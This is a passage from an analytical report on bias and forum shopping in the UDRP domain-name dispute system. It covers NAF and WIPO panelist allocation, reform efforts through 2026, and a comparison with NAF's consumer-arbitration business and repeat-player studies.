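If steering harmed respondents, it probably did so mostly in defaults, the cases in which the respondent filed no response. Mueller's *Success by Default* (2002) examined 3,362 decided cases, 52 per cent of them defaults. Complainants won 99 per cent of defaults at NAF, where decisions regularly stated that silence "permits the inference that the Complainant's allegations are true". At eResolution, panelists insisted that the complainant still had to prove its case, and respondents won 22 per cent of defaults.

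Mueller thought most defaults were tacit admissions. Defending a name costs more than a cybersquatter paid for it, so it is rational to let the name go when a complaint arrives. One respondent had 29 cases and defaulted in all of them. But in roughly a quarter of all defaults, Mueller saw no solid evidence of bad faith beyond the respondent's silence. Since respondents won only 4 per cent of defaults, about a fifth of default complaints would then have succeeded without such evidence. Mueller called his estimate rough, and it rests on his own reading of decisions that record only one side's facts.

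He gave the example of an Italian software company, Full System, which registered openmail.com in 1997 and used it to offer email accounts. Hewlett-Packard had a trademark on OpenMail and filed a complaint at NAF. Full System did not answer and lost the name. Hewlett-Packard also sought openview.com and openview.org, but the holder, who resold its OpenView software, answered and kept both.

The problem persists. In *JJN Solutions Blog*, Neuman criticised a March 2026 Forum decision on caresoft.co. The panel took the domain name for a misspelling of the complainant's trademark, Carahsoft, and saw no plausible legitimate reason to register it. Neuman pointed out that a simple search turns up numerous companies called Caresoft. WIPO's guidance allows panelists to look up such facts but does not require it, and when the respondent does not take part, nobody else will.

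### Ten years later

In March 2010 Zak Muscovitch, a lawyer who represents domain name holders, published a new count of NAF cases. According to TheDomains' *1 NAF Panelist Out of 141* (2010), one panelist had sat in about 966 of nearly 10,000 cases, almost always appointed by NAF, and had found for the complainant in over 97 per cent of them. Geist (2010), in *Study on NAF Domain Name Dispute Resolution Finds Disproportionate Panelist Allocation*, took this as a sign that the concerns of 2001 remained. Muscovitch's firm later gave annual averages for the ten busiest panelists, which imply that together they had decided around six in ten of NAF's cases.

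The firm repeated the exercise two years later. Ettedgui's *2012 Domain Name Dispute Study* (2012) covers the 28 months after the first count and follows the seven of those ten panelists who were still on the roster. Adding up its tallies gives these totals:

| NAF panelists, March 2010 to July 2012 | Cases decided | Complainant won |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of the ten busiest from 2010 | 1,921 | 94% |
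| Everyone else | 2,223 | 87% |

An even split among the 136 panelists on the roster would have given each about 30 cases, but the busiest had 356. Six of the seven received more cases per year than before the first study, so the publicity had not led NAF to spread the work.

Muscovitch's clients have an interest in these findings, but the counts come from NAF's own database and anyone could check them. The seven-point gap in win rates is too large to be due to chance with this many cases, but it could arise without any difference in outlook. At NAF's 2002 rates, it would appear if the share of defaults were 23 percentage points higher among the busy panelists' cases than among everyone else's. The study also did not separate single-panelist cases from three-member ones, which complainants win less often. One of the seven busy panelists had sat on only two three-member panels in 192 cases,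 so the other panelists probably handled most of the three-member cases.

NAF told ICANN that it tried to rotate panelists fairly, but that some refused most cases, some had conflicts of interest, and some took too long to accept. This would explain why some panelists had more cases than others, but hardly why one had nearly a thousand.

Domain Name Wire then ran the same kind of count for WIPO and got the opposite result. WIPO's five busiest panelists up to early 2010 were all in the quarter of panelists who ruled for complainants least often, as were eight of the busiest ten. Its most frequent appointee had 293 cases, too few to reach NAF's top ten. One panelist with at least 50 cases had found for the complainant in only 33 per cent. That is some evidence against the suspicion that WIPO kept panelists who often ruled against complainants off its panels, though the figures don't show how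 many of his appointments came from WIPO and how many from the parties.

WIPO said it considered language, nationality, availability, experience and relevant expertise when choosing panelists. If it gave the harder cases to its most experienced panelists, they would rule for complainants less often even if they had no sympathy for respondents. John Berryhill, commenting on the article, defended that practice, arguing that a dispute over a name like MicrosoftPorn.com takes little thought and a harder one should go to someone who knows the field. So the pattern at both providers could come from sorting cases by difficulty, with NAF's regulars taking the easy ones and WIPO's taking the hard ones.

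There are few more recent figures on concentration. The closest comes from the Georgia Tech study, which identified 95 panelists whose decisions ran late more often when they had more work. These panelists decided 30,045 cases, about 40 per cent of those examined. The study selected them for their delays, not their caseloads, so the busiest 95 panelists must have decided at least as large a share. But the figure covers 1999 to 2024 and combines the providers, so it does not show how Forum or WIPO appoints panelists today.

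### One panelist or three

Providers have the least control over three-member panels, because the parties help choose the members. These panels rule for respondents more often than single-member panels do, as we would expect if providers lean towards complainants.

| Complainant's win rate | One panelist | Three panelists |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions to July 2001 (Geist) | 83% | 60% |
| Contested decisions to February 2002 (Geist) | 68% | 46% |
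| Contested decisions, 1999–2024 (Adjibi and colleagues) | Over 70% at four providers, 63% at the Canadian centre | Below 50% |
| Defaults, 1999–2024 (Adjibi and colleagues) | Over 95% at most providers | Over 70% at most providers |

The gap has lasted for 25 years, and Geist showed that it hardly shrinks when defaults are excluded. He took this as evidence that providers' power to appoint panelists had influenced results. But cases do not reach three-member panels at random. A respondent who wants one must help pay for it, and few would do that for a name they expected to lose. Complainants asked for most of the three-member panels in Geist's data, which surprised him because they usually did better with one panelist. Andrew Christie, a legal scholar whom Adjibi and colleagues cite, suggested that each side asks for three panelists when it thinks the outcome is uncertain.

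Selection of this kind could produce the whole gap. If complainants deserved to win 85 per cent of clear contested cases and 40 per cent of close ones, and panels of either size judged them identically, single panelists would reach Geist's 68 per cent if 62 per cent of their cases were clear. Three-member panels would reach his 46 per cent if 13 per cent of theirs were. These proportions are invented, but the published data don't rule them out.

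The defaults in the last row of the table are further evidence of this. A respondent who files nothing cannot have asked for three panelists, so the complainant must have requested and paid for them, presumably because it doubted its case. Complainants win a smaller share of these cases than of ordinary defaults, even though no opponent nominates anyone to the panel.

A three-member panel may still judge differently from a single panelist. A panelist who sits with two others has to persuade at least one of them, and a panelist whom the respondent nominated will make sure that the defence gets a hearing. Some respondents evidently think a three-member panel is worth the money. Adjibi and colleagues found 16 respondents who had each faced at least ten disputes and won 60 per cent or more. In a sample of ten cases involving these respondents, three-member panels had decided nine. The data cannot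 show whether these respondents won because of the panel or because they held good names and knew how to defend them.

### Panelists who also work for trademark owners

Most panelists are trademark lawyers. Mueller complained in 2002 that the overwhelming majority worked for firms that served trademark holders, and that many represented complainants in other UDRP cases. Even Donahey, who had defended the system as fundamentally fair, thought it would look better if no panelist represented complainants. Hornle found that panels had consistently declined to disqualify panelists for having a background in trademark law. A party has to show something stronger than a hint of bias, such as a financial interest or the panelist's past work for the other side, and the rules provide no independent body to hear the objection. When she wrote, NAF was the only UDRP provider whose own rules allowed challenges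 on such grounds, and NAF itself decided them.

Direct conflicts are rare. Adjibi and colleagues looked up the 20 most active panelists at each provider and identified 46 intellectual property lawyers. Eighteen of them belonged to firms that had represented complainants, in a total of 2,925 disputes. They then searched for complainants who had appeared before a panelist and later hired that panelist's firm. They found eight, who had nine cases before the panelists and were later represented by the panelists' firms in 39. The gap averaged three years, and the shortest was 384 days.

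This rules out the crudest suspicion, that panelists sell rulings to future clients. But the study could not detect a panelist who sees domain names as a trademark lawyer does, or one who hopes for more appointments from the provider, because neither would show up in a list of clients. Only the second matters for steering. At WIPO's $1,000 a case, a few dozen appointments a year would earn a panelist tens of thousands of dollars.

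### Complaints brought in bad faith

Trademark owners sometimes abuse the system too, and panels can respond by finding reverse domain name hijacking. In the 2025 ks.com case, which GigaLaw quotes, the panel found that the complainant had assumed the identity of defunct companies and apparently fabricated a document. In another case, over watertimer.com, the complainant tried to win the name through the UDRP after failing to buy it.

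Adjibi and colleagues counted 596 findings of reverse domain name hijacking (RDNH), about 0.6 per cent of the decisions published by August 2024. Some panels gave more than one reason. In 351 cases the complainant had no evidence that the holder registered the name in bad faith, in 290 it had acquired its trademark long after the registration, and in 169 it had first tried to buy the name. The running list *RDNH Findings* has ten entries for July and the first half of August 2026, five of which list a lawyer for the complainant.

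The rate of bad-faith findings against complainants has risen since, to 1.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and, according to Domain Name Wire, 1.24 per cent in the fourth. Complainants may be behaving worse, or panelists may have become more willing to make that finding. In the second quarter of 2025 panels refused to transfer about 5 per cent of disputed names, so roughly one in four failed complaints ended with a finding of bad faith.

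Even so, the count understates the abuse. Adjibi and colleagues point out that panelists have no guidelines on when to make the finding and often avoid it. Respondents get no money from it, so they have little reason to argue for it. Some holders give up their names after a threatening letter, before any case begins. Panels also make the finding only when they reject a complaint. An abusive complaint that succeeded, perhaps because the holder never answered, is counted as an ordinary win for the complainant, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

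### How to separate bias from case mix

Different panelists decided different cases, which weakens all the comparisons so far. A provider could remove this weakness by randomly assigning single-panelist cases, for a trial period, among panelists who were available, spoke the right language and had no conflict. Each panelist would then receive, on average, the same share of defaults and close disputes, so any lasting difference in complainants' win rates would come from the panelists. Multiplying each panelist's rate by their previous share of cases and adding the results would show how often complainants would have won under the old allocation. The effect of steering is the difference between that figure and complainants' overall win rate in the trial.

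Forum would have enough cases for the trial in 16 months. It issues about 2,500 decisions a year, and if respondents contest 30 per cent of them, that makes about 750 contested cases, where the panelist's outlook counts most. Comparing 500 contested cases before the usual panelists with 500 before other panelists would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of eight percentage points.

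Random assignment shows whether panelists differ but not which of them is right. To find that out, researchers could remove the result and the names of the panelist and the provider from a sample of old files, then have several panelists from different providers decide each case again. If the new panelists rejected many of the complaints that NAF's regular panelists had upheld, bias would be the better explanation. If they agreed, the regular panelists had received easy cases. The same method would settle the argument about three-member panels, since one panelist and a panel of three could each decide the same file.

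Adjibi and colleagues left to future work whether panelists interpret the rules fairly. Their public data would be enough to count appointments by provider and year, but having other panelists re-decide cases blind would require the parties' original submissions. Providers publish only the decisions, in which the first panelist has already chosen which facts to mention, so this test would need the providers' cooperation.

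## What has been reformed since 2000, and what has not?

Since 2000 ICANN has made only small changes to the UDRP's procedure. Parties now file by email, and registrars have a deadline for locking a disputed name. ICANN also created a faster procedure for newer domains, and WIPO publishes summaries of how panels read the policy. The complainant still chooses the provider and normally pays it, and ICANN still has no contracts with UDRP providers. ICANN has put off a full review since 2011, and there was no sign of it by October 2026.

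### Changes to the procedure

Parties had to file on paper as well as electronically until March 2010, when an ICANN rule change took effect. WIPO had proposed the change in December 2008. Filing became cheaper for both sides, though complainants gained more because most respondents never file anything. The change did not affect how complainants choose providers or how providers choose panelists.

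The rules on locking took longer to reform. The 1999 policy required registrars to leave a disputed name as it was but did not explain how. Complainants had to send the holder a copy of the complaint when they filed it, and some cybersquatters, once warned, moved the name elsewhere. ICANN's board adopted a solution in September 2013, and registrars have had to follow it since July 2015. The new rules ended the complainant's duty to warn the holder and introduced the two-day deadline for the lock. In return, respondents gained their four optional extra days.

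Registrars do not always keep to the timetable. In Georgia Tech's *Comments on the Initial Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025), Vinny Adjibi reported that three-quarters of registrars usually confirmed the holder's details within two business days, but that delays of up to 12 business days affected 11 per cent of disputes. Almost 3,000 names stayed with the losing side for four months after the decision, while attackers used them. These delays hurt complainants and the public, but they are the registrars' responsibility and are unrelated to a provider's wish to attract cases.

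ICANN created the Uniform Rapid Suspension system (URS) for the hundreds of new domain endings, such as .shop, that it began to admit in 2013. A complaint costs a few hundred dollars, the domain holder has 14 days to answer, and one examiner normally decides. The complainant needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the UDRP's. If the complainant wins, the name stops working until the registration runs out, but the complainant does not get the name.

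ICANN wrote several safeguards into the URS that the UDRP lacks. Providers must rotate examiners as far as feasible, to avoid "forum or examiner shopping". The losing side can make an internal appeal to a new panel, and a complainant that files two abusive complaints loses access for a year. ICANN also signed a memorandum of understanding with each URS provider. Rotation removes one way for providers to favour complainants, but providers still have a reason to do so because complainants choose and pay them.

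Trademark owners can also avoid these safeguards by filing the same dispute under the UDRP, and most do. According to WIPO-ICA (2025), a review team that WIPO set up with the Internet Commerce Association, the URS is little used because it does not cover older domains such as .com and only suspends the name. The owner must then keep watching the name in case somebody registers it again.

WIPO's summaries of case law have probably done more to limit forum shopping, although that was not their purpose. WIPO published the first *WIPO Overview* in 2005 and new editions in 2011 and 2017. Panelists at other providers also cite it, though it does not bind them. If panelists everywhere read the policy the same way, a complainant has less to gain by choosing one provider over another, which may be one reason win rates have converged.

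A uniform reading can still favour one side, and WIPO, the largest provider, writes the summary. In the 2011 edition, WIPO recorded two opposing views on whether critics may use a company's trademark as their domain name. In the 2017 edition, it wrote that the right to criticise "does not necessarily extend to" a name identical to the trademark. Panelists could still side with the critics, but they now had to depart from the published consensus to do so.

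### Providers without contracts

ICANN has detailed contracts with registrars and the registries that run domains such as .com, but it merely approves UDRP providers. The Internet Commerce Association (ICA), which has represented domain name investors since 2006, wanted ICANN to sign a standard contract with every provider so that it could enforce uniform procedures.

ICANN's staff rejected the idea of contracts with providers in a status report in July 2013. They reasoned that providers already had to follow the policy and the rules, and that ICANN could withdraw its approval from one that did not, so contracts would be a cumbersome way to reach the same result. ICA replied that withdrawing approval was too drastic to be a credible threat, whereas a contract could set out smaller penalties. ICA also thought it odd that ICANN had contracts with the companies that sell domain names but none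 with the providers, whose panels could take those names away.

ICA was right about the threat of removal, because Forum handled about a third of all complaints and removing it would have disrupted the whole system. ICANN's argument also holds only for conduct that the rules cover, and they do not cover how a provider allocates cases. A provider could have sent every case to the same six panelists without breaking a rule. A contract would have helped only if ICANN had written an allocation rule into it, as it did for the URS.

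### Fifteen years of postponement

ICANN's staff had advised against a review in 2011. Their report, which WIPO quotes on its project page, concluded that starting one "may ultimately undermine" the UDRP and harm those who relied on it. The decision belonged to the Council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for domains such as .com. In December 2011 the Council chose to wait until it could examine the UDRP together with the new trademark protections, including the URS.

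That work began in February 2016. Its first phase covered the new protections, and its second was to cover the UDRP. The first phase produced its final report in November 2020, and ICANN was still carrying out the recommendations in February 2026, according to GAC's *Review of the Uniform Dispute Resolution Procedure (UDRP)*, a briefing for ICANN's committee of governments.

To help define the second phase, the Council asked ICANN's staff for a report on how well the UDRP was working. The staff published it in March 2022 and revised it in July after public comments. The report gave fees, win rates and processing times but left the decision on changes to the Council.

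In their comments, trademark owners' groups mostly considered the policy a success and wanted few changes, while groups representing domain name holders wanted better protection against weak or abusive complaints. Commenters also disagreed about who should carry out the review. MARQUES, a European association of brand owners, wanted ICANN to let WIPO select and chair a group of experts. Some governments hoped to extend the UDRP to geographical indications, which are protected place names for products such as cheese and wine.

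The Council then postponed the second phase for 18 months in April 2023, for six more months in October 2024, and for another six in May 2025. It wanted to finish carrying out the first phase, which kept running late, before starting the second.

### The 2025 proposals

WIPO and ICA started a review of their own while the Council waited. The two organisations represent interests that usually clash, and their team had 16 members:

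- seven panelists
- four lawyers who represent parties
- two teachers of WIPO's workshop for domain name lawyers
- a member of ICANN's board
- a domain name investor
- a representative of brand owners

It also consulted 28 outside experts. Brian Beckham, who runs WIPO's domain name disputes section, coordinated the project with Zak Muscovitch, ICA's general counsel. Muscovitch had published the 2010 count of how NAF shared out its cases.

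The team published a draft in April 2025, received 80 comments and issued its final report on 2 December. It sorted 24 topics into the four categories below, which WIPO-ICA's *Executive Summary Table of Recommendations* (2025) sets out in full.

| Category | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and ready to carry out | 12 | A second notice to the holder, from the registrar; both sides' consent before a complainant withdraws; naming panelists who dissent; money from ICANN |
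| Unanimous in principle, details open | 5 | Appeals; a faster procedure for some cases; permanent cancellation of a name |
| No agreed solution | 4 | Appointment and quality of panelists; free speech |
| No change | 3 | Making the loser pay; compulsory mediation; time limits on complaints |

Two of the agreed changes would help respondents directly. A notice from the registrar could reduce defaults, because people who ignore an email from an unknown organisation in Geneva may open one from the company that sold them the name. If the respondent wants a decision, the rule on withdrawal would stop a complainant from dropping a case it expects to lose.

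The funding proposal comes closest to addressing the incentive problem. The team estimated that one cent from each registration or renewal would raise about $2 million a year. At current single-panelist fees, the 8,476 decisions of 2025 cost about $12 million, so roughly six cents per registration would have paid for all of them. But even if ICANN paid for every case, a provider would still earn nothing from a case that the complainant filed elsewhere. The team had smaller aims, such as lower fees for small firms, training and better pay for panelists.

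All team members supported the idea of an internal appeal. Courts in some countries will not hear a challenge to a UDRP decision, and suing abroad is expensive. An appeal would also give the losing side a cheaper way to correct an occasional mistake. Nominet, which runs .uk, told the team that its own appeals are rare but valuable. The members disagreed about details such as whether appeal decisions should bind later panels and whether only single-panelist decisions should be open to appeal. Some thought an appeal was not a priority.

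An appeal would reduce the benefit of choosing a favourable provider only if a different body appointed the appeal panel. The team discussed having one body run all appeals and suggested WIPO, because it had created the UDRP. WIPO would then compete with the other providers for cases while overseeing appeals against their decisions. Appeals would also do little for the majority of respondents, who never answer the complaint.

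The team considered appointing panelists by automatic rotation, in which the next available panelist takes the next case. Some members liked this, while others wanted providers to consider expertise, nationality and language. They also discussed whether panelists should be allowed to represent parties in other cases. A ban could deprive the system of experts and would be harder on lawyers who work alone, since panelists at larger firms could have colleagues file instead. The team reached no agreement on either question. It mentioned only continuing education and a possible process for complaints about panelists.

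The objection to rotation is weaker than it looks, because a provider could rotate cases among panelists with the right language and experience. The URS already has such a rule, with exceptions. Seven of the 16 members were panelists, whose appointments would depend on the outcome, and this may have mattered.

The team advised against making the loser pay costs. Awards would be hard to enforce without a deposit from both parties, and a deposit could prevent poorer domain holders from defending themselves. It would also be easier to collect from a losing trademark owner than from a losing cybersquatter, which the team called "vastly inequitable". These are good reasons not to make every loser pay, but they are less convincing when a panel has found that the complainant acted in bad faith. That complainant chose to bring the case and has already paid a fee, and the provider could collect a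 deposit at the same time. The team did not propose this narrower rule.

The choice of provider was not among the 24 topics, and the team did not mention forum shopping in its final report or repeat ICA's old demand for contracts. It asked ICANN to enforce the rules on registrars more firmly but proposed nothing similar for providers.

The team focused on topics where agreement was likely, but that does not fully explain the omission, because it also had a category for topics it wanted to leave alone. WIPO handles well over half of all cases, so it has little reason to question how complainants choose a provider. ICA's members have less at stake than other domain holders, because an investor with a valuable name can pay for a three-member panel and so help choose who decides, whichever provider the complainant picks. The owner of a small website is less likely to pay for one.

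### What critics told the team

Several critics had pointed out these gaps in June 2025, while the team was still taking comments. Georgia Tech asked it to acknowledge forum shopping and call for a separate part of the ICANN review on it, citing its estimate for a third of disputes. Even a weak estimate is a reason to examine the question, and the team could have disputed the number instead of omitting the topic.

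Georgia Tech also asked for explicit rules on when a conflict of interest disqualifies a panelist. Another request concerned a proposal to suspend names automatically when the holder does not answer. Holders who do not answer sometimes win, so some suspended names would belong to people with a good claim. The team kept the proposal as one of four options for a faster procedure. In its version, the holder could have the suspension lifted by answering later, and a panel would decide the case before any transfer.

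Tushnet, Kleiman, Stoltz and colleagues (2025), a group of academics and civil liberties lawyers, objected to the whole project in *Comments to the Initial Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team*. They did not question the team's good faith but thought it shared the outlook of trademark owners. WIPO had records of every case since 1999, including those of holders who tried to reach it by email before they defaulted, yet the team relied on interviews with experts and had not talked to any ordinary holders who had lost their names. The group also doubted that WIPO, as a major provider, could ask hard questions about the structure of its own business.

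In Chile, by contrast, the national registry helps domain holders find a lawyer. In 2024, holders with a lawyer won more than 60 per cent of .cl cases, compared with about 25 per cent for holders overall. Holders lost at least 95 per cent of UDRP cases that year. These figures do not show how much lawyers help, since lawyers may take the stronger cases and .cl disputes may differ from .com disputes. But the team could have collected evidence of this kind.

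The group also worried that complainants would use the names of dissenting panelists to avoid those who rule against trademark owners. The team answered that parties need this information when they nominate panelists, and that it had seen no sign that panelists were afraid to dissent. The group's worry and the team's answer could both be right, because complainants and respondents would use the same information for opposite purposes.

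Forum saw a provider's role differently from WIPO. It praised the project but declined to comment on many of the substantive proposals because it considers itself a neutral administrator.

### The second phase in 2026

The last postponement ran out in November 2025 without a new decision. In February 2026 a GNSO Council (2026) planning paper listed the UDRP review among several possible projects and rated the effort required as high. The Council would first have to study the WIPO-ICA report, decide whether it needed more analysis and appoint a group to write a new charter. The paper recommended a review "as narrowly focused as possible", which makes the review less likely to cover questions such as provider choice.

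In May the GNSO Council agreed to try a scoring system for ranking its projects, and its *Step-by-Step Guide* (2026) lists the UDRP review as one of five candidates. Each group in the Council gives a project one to five points on each of five criteria: importance, community demand, complexity, resources and deliverability. Easier projects get more points on the last three, so 15 of the 25 points depend on how manageable the work is. A review that everyone considered vital but very hard would get 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 13 points, while a routine project with 3s for importance and demand and 4s for the rest would get 18. The guide warns that a low score may reflect difficulty and not a lack of importance, and the Council can depart from the ranking.

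Some members distrusted the exercise. According to the minutes of the GNSO Council's June meeting, Farzaneh Badii, who represents noncommercial users, expected each group to score in its own interest. The Council was due to discuss the results on 10 September. The agenda for its 1 October webinar listed updates on three other projects but nothing on the UDRP.

An amendment for complainants that are intergovernmental organisations is further along. These organisations often have immunity from national courts, so they have trouble accepting the rule that a losing domain holder can sue them. The June minutes describe a compromise under which such a dispute could move to arbitration, and a public comment period was to follow. Arbitration would replace the court case for a small group of disputes, but the amendment would not change who chooses the provider.

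### Why reform is slow

Philip Corwin, who helped found ICA and later co-chaired the first phase of the review, asked people at ICANN why they were reluctant to start the second. In *UDRP Review Is a Test of the MSM* (CircleID, 2026; "MSM" is ICANN's multistakeholder model of making policy), he reports that they thought the first phase had taken too long and produced too little, feared that a review would weaken the UDRP for trademark owners, and had too much other work.

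The Council can start work on a policy with the votes of more than a third of each of its two houses, or more than two-thirds of one. Changing the policy is much harder, because the working group has to reach consensus. Corwin, who wants the review, tries to reassure trademark owners that the chance of a disruptive change "approaches zero". If one did get through, he expects governments to object and ICANN's board to reject it. The same obstacles protect the complainant's right to choose the provider, because trademark owners can block any change to it by refusing to agree and have no reason to give it up.

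The people who would have to give up their time to review the UDRP are mostly content with it. Trademark owners win more than nine in ten decisions. Registrars benefit too, because trademark owners who can use the UDRP have less reason to sue them. At a meeting of registries and registrars in Manchester in April 2026, the organiser of a session on the UDRP could not find anyone from these companies to join the panel.

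Domain name holders are scattered, and someone who loses one name is unlikely to spend years in an ICANN working group to improve the odds for the next person. ICA has the staff and the motive to take part, but it speaks for investors. Corwin points out that its members, unlike other holders, profit from high resale prices for domain names. The Noncommercial Stakeholder Group, which represents noncommercial users in the GNSO, listed "UDRP Independent Study" on the agenda for a March meeting (NCSG 2026).

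ICANN expects evidence for a change of policy, and the providers hold most of it. They publish decisions in different formats and often leave out basic facts. Georgia Tech found that the vast majority of published cases omitted the date the registrar carried out the decision, although the rules require that date. The WIPO-ICA team recommended a common template for decisions, but most members opposed a machine-readable format because of the burden on providers. They also rejected a suggestion to publish the case files, which contain personal data and business records.

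This last obstacle has shrunk. Computer scientists have now extracted data from 90,000 decisions without the providers' help, and Corwin argues that the UDRP's long record makes it easier to review than the newer procedures were. ICANN could also make the missing files available by approving only providers that give independent researchers access to them under confidentiality. This would not require agreement on who should choose providers.

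## What happened when businesses chose the arbitrator in consumer disputes?

NAF also decided whether Americans owed money on their credit cards, a far larger business than domain name disputes. Banks named NAF in their customer agreements, so they chose the provider before any dispute arose. In July 2009 Minnesota sued NAF for concealing its financial ties to a debt collector. Within days NAF agreed to take no new consumer cases, though it kept its domain name work. Creditors won nearly every claim that NAF arbitrators ruled on, but they win nearly every debt case in court too. Better evidence of unfairness is that arbitrators decided the same kind of claim in opposite ways.

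### How the clause works

An arbitration clause commits both sides to a private, binding decision instead of a lawsuit. NAF gave companies model wording for these clauses. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Complaint* includes one version, under which any dispute "shall be resolved by binding arbitration by the National Arbitration Forum". Customers accepted the clause by keeping their credit card. If the bank decided that a customer had not paid, it could file a claim with NAF or sell the debt to a firm that would. NAF picked the arbitrator unless the parties agreed on one. The winner could then ask a court to enter the award as a judgment.

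Cardholders had less protection than domain name holders, who can still sue after losing. A cardholder who lost an arbitration could overturn the award only on narrow grounds such as fraud.

Since companies chose the provider, NAF marketed itself to them, a practice known as forum selling. It employed a Vice President of Clause Placement and paid its sales staff partly by commission. Its drafting guide advised companies to put the clause in the original contract, because the parties were unlikely to agree to arbitration once a dispute had begun. One presentation to a lender quoted customer service staff as saying that people who ask what arbitration is "basically hand you the money". NAF also drafted claim forms for some creditors. First USA Bank alone paid NAF $5.3 million between January 1998 and November 1999, according to O'Donnell (2007), in *The Arbitration Trap*, a report for the consumer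 group Public Citizen.

### What the California cases show

Since 2003 California has required arbitration companies to publish basic data on their consumer cases. NAF put each case on a separate page, which made patterns hard to see, so O'Donnell's team combined the pages into a database of 33,948 cases from January 2003 to March 2007. NAF had labelled all but 15 as debt collection, and consumers had filed only 118 of them. In 14,654 cases NAF named no arbitrator, mostly because the parties settled or the claim ended without an award. The table shows the outcomes of the remaining cases.

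| How the case ended | Cases | Business won | Consumer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on documents | 16,056 | 16,054 | 2 |
| Decision after a hearing | 2,019 | 1,991 | 28 |
| Dismissal | 772 | 21 | 751 |
| Award recording a settlement | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Other settlement | 422 | – | – |
| All | 19,294 | 18,091 (93.8%) | 781 (4.0%) |

Almost all the consumers' wins were dismissals. When arbitrators ruled on the claim itself, they found for the business in 18,045 of 18,075 cases, or 99.8 per cent.

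NAF also gave most of the cases to a few arbitrators, as it did with domain names. Of 148 arbitrators, 28 handled 89.5 per cent of the cases. The busiest arbitrator signed 68 awards in one day and gave the creditors all of the $919,306 they had claimed. Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor who used to arbitrate for NAF, told O'Donnell that even an uncomplicated case took her about an hour.

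The industry's defenders replied that most of these people owed the money and never answered the claim. Christopher Drahozal, a law professor, told Congress that a win rate means nothing without a baseline (*Statement of Christopher R. Drahozal*, 2009). He offered two court baselines. Creditors won 99.7 per cent of the judgments in a sample of Oklahoma debt cases, and the US government won 297 of 298 judgments on unpaid student loans, 286 of them by default.

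Those rates match the 99.8 per cent at NAF, so the win rate gives no reason to think that NAF was harder on debtors than the courts. But the comparison doesn't show that either was careful, because most of the court judgments were defaults too, with the creditor's evidence unchallenged. In a House Oversight Committee report (2012), Republican staff argued that results in court were "abysmal for consumers", which is weak support for arbitration.

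### The same claims before different arbitrators

For the House Domestic Policy Subcommittee's *Arbitration Abuse* (2009), Democratic staff on the same committee read the files of 230 claims that one debt buyer had brought in California. The claims were identical except for the date, the amount and the debtor's name. Two arbitrators dismissed all 58 claims they handled, while three others granted all 172 of theirs in full.

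NAF's rules allowed an arbitrator to dismiss a claim if the creditor had taken more than 120 days to notify the consumer. The creditor had missed this limit in 160 of the 230 claims. The outcome of these late claims depended on the arbitrator, since the first two dismissed all 48 they received and the other three granted all 112 of theirs. The staff had chosen these arbitrators because their decisions diverged, so the comparison doesn't show how common such differences were. A consumer who was notified late may still have owed the debt.

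The staff thought that NAF gave fewer cases to arbitrators who ruled for consumers. O'Donnell's figures only partly support this. The two arbitrators who dismissed everything were still among the 28 busiest, with 597 and 571 cases, while the three who granted everything had 743, 899 and 901.

Creditors could also remove an arbitrator outright with a form letter that gave no real reason, which trademark owners cannot do under the UDRP. Bartholet was removed from about a dozen cases after she awarded a cardholder $48,000 against a credit card company, and she resigned over what she called "apparent systematic bias in favor of the financial services industry". In Maine, an arbitrator who had dismissed many defective claims received no more cases there after NAF wrote a rule that excluded him for not being a Maine lawyer. These are individual examples, but other arbitrators could learn from them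 that ruling against a creditor might lose them work.

### Minnesota's lawsuit

Minnesota alleged that the same investors had bought into both the arbitrator and the debt collectors. In June 2007 funds controlled by Accretive, a New York investment group, paid $42 million for 40 per cent of Forthright, the company that ran NAF's operations and took most of its revenue. Accretive also owned 68.7 per cent of Axiant, a debt collector that had taken over the collection business of three law firms. People connected with those firms owned the rest of Axiant. Two of the firms had filed 125,000 of the 214,000 consumer claims NAF received in 2006.

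NAF told the public that it had no relationship with any party that used its services. But one executive wrote privately in November 2006 that he could not "overstate our concern over the Mann Bracken relationship", referring to one of the law firms. He suggested setting up a new fund so that no public information would connect Accretive with NAF. When a reporter began asking questions in 2008, two Accretive principals left Forthright's board but stayed involved in the business.

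This ownership does not explain the results in California. O'Donnell's data end in March 2007, three months before the investment closed, and the subcommittee's files also predate it. NAF was already courting creditors and concentrating cases among a few arbitrators. It depended on creditors because they chose it, and would have done so without the investment.

The state sued under its laws on consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising. To win, it had to show that NAF had misled people about its neutrality, but it didn't have to show that any award was wrong. Forthright's chief executive made this point in the company's defence, according to the newspaper story *State gets arbitrator to halt its work*. NAF admitted nothing, and he blamed the withdrawal on legal costs, the economy and uncertainty about new laws.

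Under the settlement, the National Arbitration Forum (NAF) had to stop accepting consumer arbitrations anywhere in the country, as MPR News' *'Neutral' credit dispute arbitrator to cease operations* (2009) reported. It could continue to handle disputes over domain names and cargo, and some injury insurance claims. Rhode's *Credit Card Arbitration Falls Out of Bed* explains that this work was not part of the lawsuit and that outside bodies supervised it. ICANN supervised the domain name work, but only lightly. The lawsuit did not put off trademark owners, and NAF announced that its domain filings had held steady in 2009.

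The settlement covered only new cases. Consumers brought a class action over the old ones, and in 2011 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota approved a deal that ended pending arbitrations worth about $1 billion and stopped Mann Bracken from collecting on awards worth about $3.8 billion. The defendants also agreed to a statement of facts about their financial relationships, and consumers could use that statement against other collectors. Class members got no money, and those with court judgments against them still had to challenge each judgment separately.

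Companies that had relied on NAF now needed another arbitrator. The law firm Ballard Spahr advised clients in *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009) to check which provider their clauses named. Those that had named only NAF could lose the right to arbitrate. In *Moss v. First Premier Bank* (2016), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to send a payday borrower's case to a different arbitrator.

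### Do regular customers win more?

NAF was an extreme case, so researchers have also studied repeat players before more respected providers. An early study, *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler, 1997), used 270 awards. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) covered all 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) handled from 2003 to 2007 under a procedure written by an employer. Of these, 1,213 ended in an award. Employees won 21.4 per cent of the awards, counting any payment, however small, as a win.

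| Type of case | Employees who won |
|---|---|
| Employer appears only once in the data | 31.6% |
| Repeat employer, arbitrator hears only one of its cases | 18.6% |
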